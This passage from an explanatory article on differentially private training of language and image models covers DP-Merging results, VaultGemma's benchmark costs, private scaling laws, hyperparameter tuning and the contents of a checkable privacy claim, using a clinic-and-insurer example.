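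| ε | Images, ordinary private training | Images, DP-Merging | Language, ordinary private training | Language, DP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1 | 52.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 76.3 | 77.8 |

At ε = 4, DP-Merging does about as well as ordinary private training at ε = 8. With ε = 4, the uphill step alone raised the image score to 60.7, the pull towards the base alone raised it to 59.8, and the two together raised it to 62.1. That is still 17.6 points below the separate private models.

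The gains are probably real, but the evidence has gaps. Liu and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the separate DP-Merging models, so part of the improvement may come from better models rather than better merging. Some of the language averages also don't match the task scores they summarise. Recalculated from those scores, the gain at ε = 4 is about 1.5 points instead of 2.2. All the tests used classifiers or models that score sentences, so they don't show how much performance a model that writes text would lose.

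To promise a total ε of 4 to someone who may appear in four datasets, each party would have to train at ε = 1 if the ε values are simply added. According to the table, ordinary private training at ε = 1 would lower scores by 11.4 points on the image tasks and 9.7 on the language tasks.

The clinic and the insurer could avoid the merging loss by keeping both private models and sending each question to the more suitable one. Parallel composition already covers publishing all the models, so this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. It takes more storage, though, and wouldn't help with a question that needs both models' skills.

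### The cost of private training itself

VaultGemma gives the clearest evidence of how much performance a model loses when it is pre-trained privately. The technical report *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
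| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three of the six tests they share and loses on the other three. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, it does barely better than guessing. Google says that privately trained models now match non-private models from about five years earlier, which seems fair. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe.

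General knowledge suffers most, as expected when training limits what a model learns from any one record. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against the real articles. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predate the articles.

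Their fine-tuning results matter more to the clinic. They fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including some about recent AI products that were not in its original training data. Without differential privacy, the share of correct claims about those products rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. At ε = 16 it reached 33.8%, and at ε = 8 it was 31.6%, slightly below the starting point. In a smaller test with invented facts, GPT-2 trained without differential privacy learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes. When trained at ε = 13 or below, it learned none, including those that occurred 60 times per pass. DP-SGD limits learning of a rare drug interaction that the clinic would like its model to know, just as it limits learning of Mirela Tansk's phone number.

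### Buying accuracy with computing power and data

A developer can recover some of the lost accuracy with larger batches. The noise that DP-SGD adds to each weight's average gradient, σC/m, shrinks as the batch size m grows. VaultGemma used σ ≈ 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. Over a billion weights, the noise vector then has a length of about 0.04C. With the same σ and batches of 1,024, its length would be about 19C, while the average of the clipped gradients is at most C long.

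Large batches use computing power that could otherwise train a larger model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured this trade-off by training versions of the language model BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at many noise levels. They estimated that the best private model trained with 10²² arithmetic operations would have about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without privacy. The usual rule for non-private training is 20 tokens of text per weight, but they found that 1,000 to 100,000 typically works better for private training with ε between 1 and 10.

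VaultGemma fits this pattern. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or some 53,000 per weight. Training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by the standard estimate of six per weight per token. The same compute could train a non-private model with about 50 billion weights under the rule of 20 tokens per weight.

Extra computing power eventually stops helping unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. For training a billion-weight model well, they suggest using one text sequence from each of a billion people, with ε around 10. According to Google's model card, VaultGemma was the largest open model pre-trained entirely with differential privacy when it was released in September 2025. Nobody seems to have released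 a larger one by December 2026.

McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, but small datasets are at a disadvantage there too. If every step uses all N records, the noise on each weight is C√T/(μN) for T steps. At the same μ, a clinic with 1,000 patients therefore has 1,000 times as much noise as a hospital group with a million.

Liu and colleagues used batches of only 16 examples, so better-tuned private training might also reduce the loss from merging. But the largest possible batch isn't always best. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) points out that with a fixed number of passes over the data, doubling the batch halves the number of training steps. The best size depends on ε and the computing budget.

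Finding good settings takes extra training runs. To develop their scaling law, VaultGemma's developers tried seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. Developers of non-private models can often tune a small model and transfer the learning rate to a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the standard transfer rule fails with DP-SGD, because noise grows with the width of a layer while the clipped gradient does not. The paper's fix adjusts the small model's noise and clipping so that each layer has the same ratio of noise to gradient as in the large model. If the clinic tunes on its real notes, it has to count the privacy loss from every trial run.

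### What a checkable privacy claim contains

An owner who advertises a merged model as private should publish enough for someone else to recalculate the guarantee. For the clinic and the insurer, the statement might contain:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| ε and δ | Clinic: ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁷. Insurer: ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁷. People in both files: ε = 5, δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Privacy unit | One person, adding or removing all their records in a file together |
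| Data covered | The clinic's notes and the insurer's customer files, but not the base model's training data |
| Training stages | DP-SGD fine-tuning, with the batch size, sampling method, noise multiplier and number of steps; refusal training and tuning on invented records only |
| Merging weights | 0.8 and 0.2, fixed before training |

If the two parties can't compare their files, they should quote the figures for people in both. The sampling method matters because the tightest privacy accounting usually assumes that each record enters each batch independently, with a fixed probability. Shuffling a file and cutting it into equal batches breaks that assumption. According to Google's blog post *VaultGemma*, the model's developers first used uniform batches and later switched to sampling each record independently. Their technical report names the accounting method and the software, so anyone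 who accepts its description of the training can check the arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues give the length of training as "10 training epochs/steps", without saying which they mean. With batches of 16, ten steps would use about 160 examples, while ten epochs would go through the whole dataset ten times. They also set δ to one divided by the number of training examples, which is looser than the usual advice.

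One of the six merging rules in the paper, RegMean, normally uses statistics that each party computes from its own training inputs. Liu and colleagues say that their merging stage used only the released models, but they don't explain how they ran RegMean without them. If the clinic computed those statistics from its real notes without adding noise, the ε from training would not cover the merged model.
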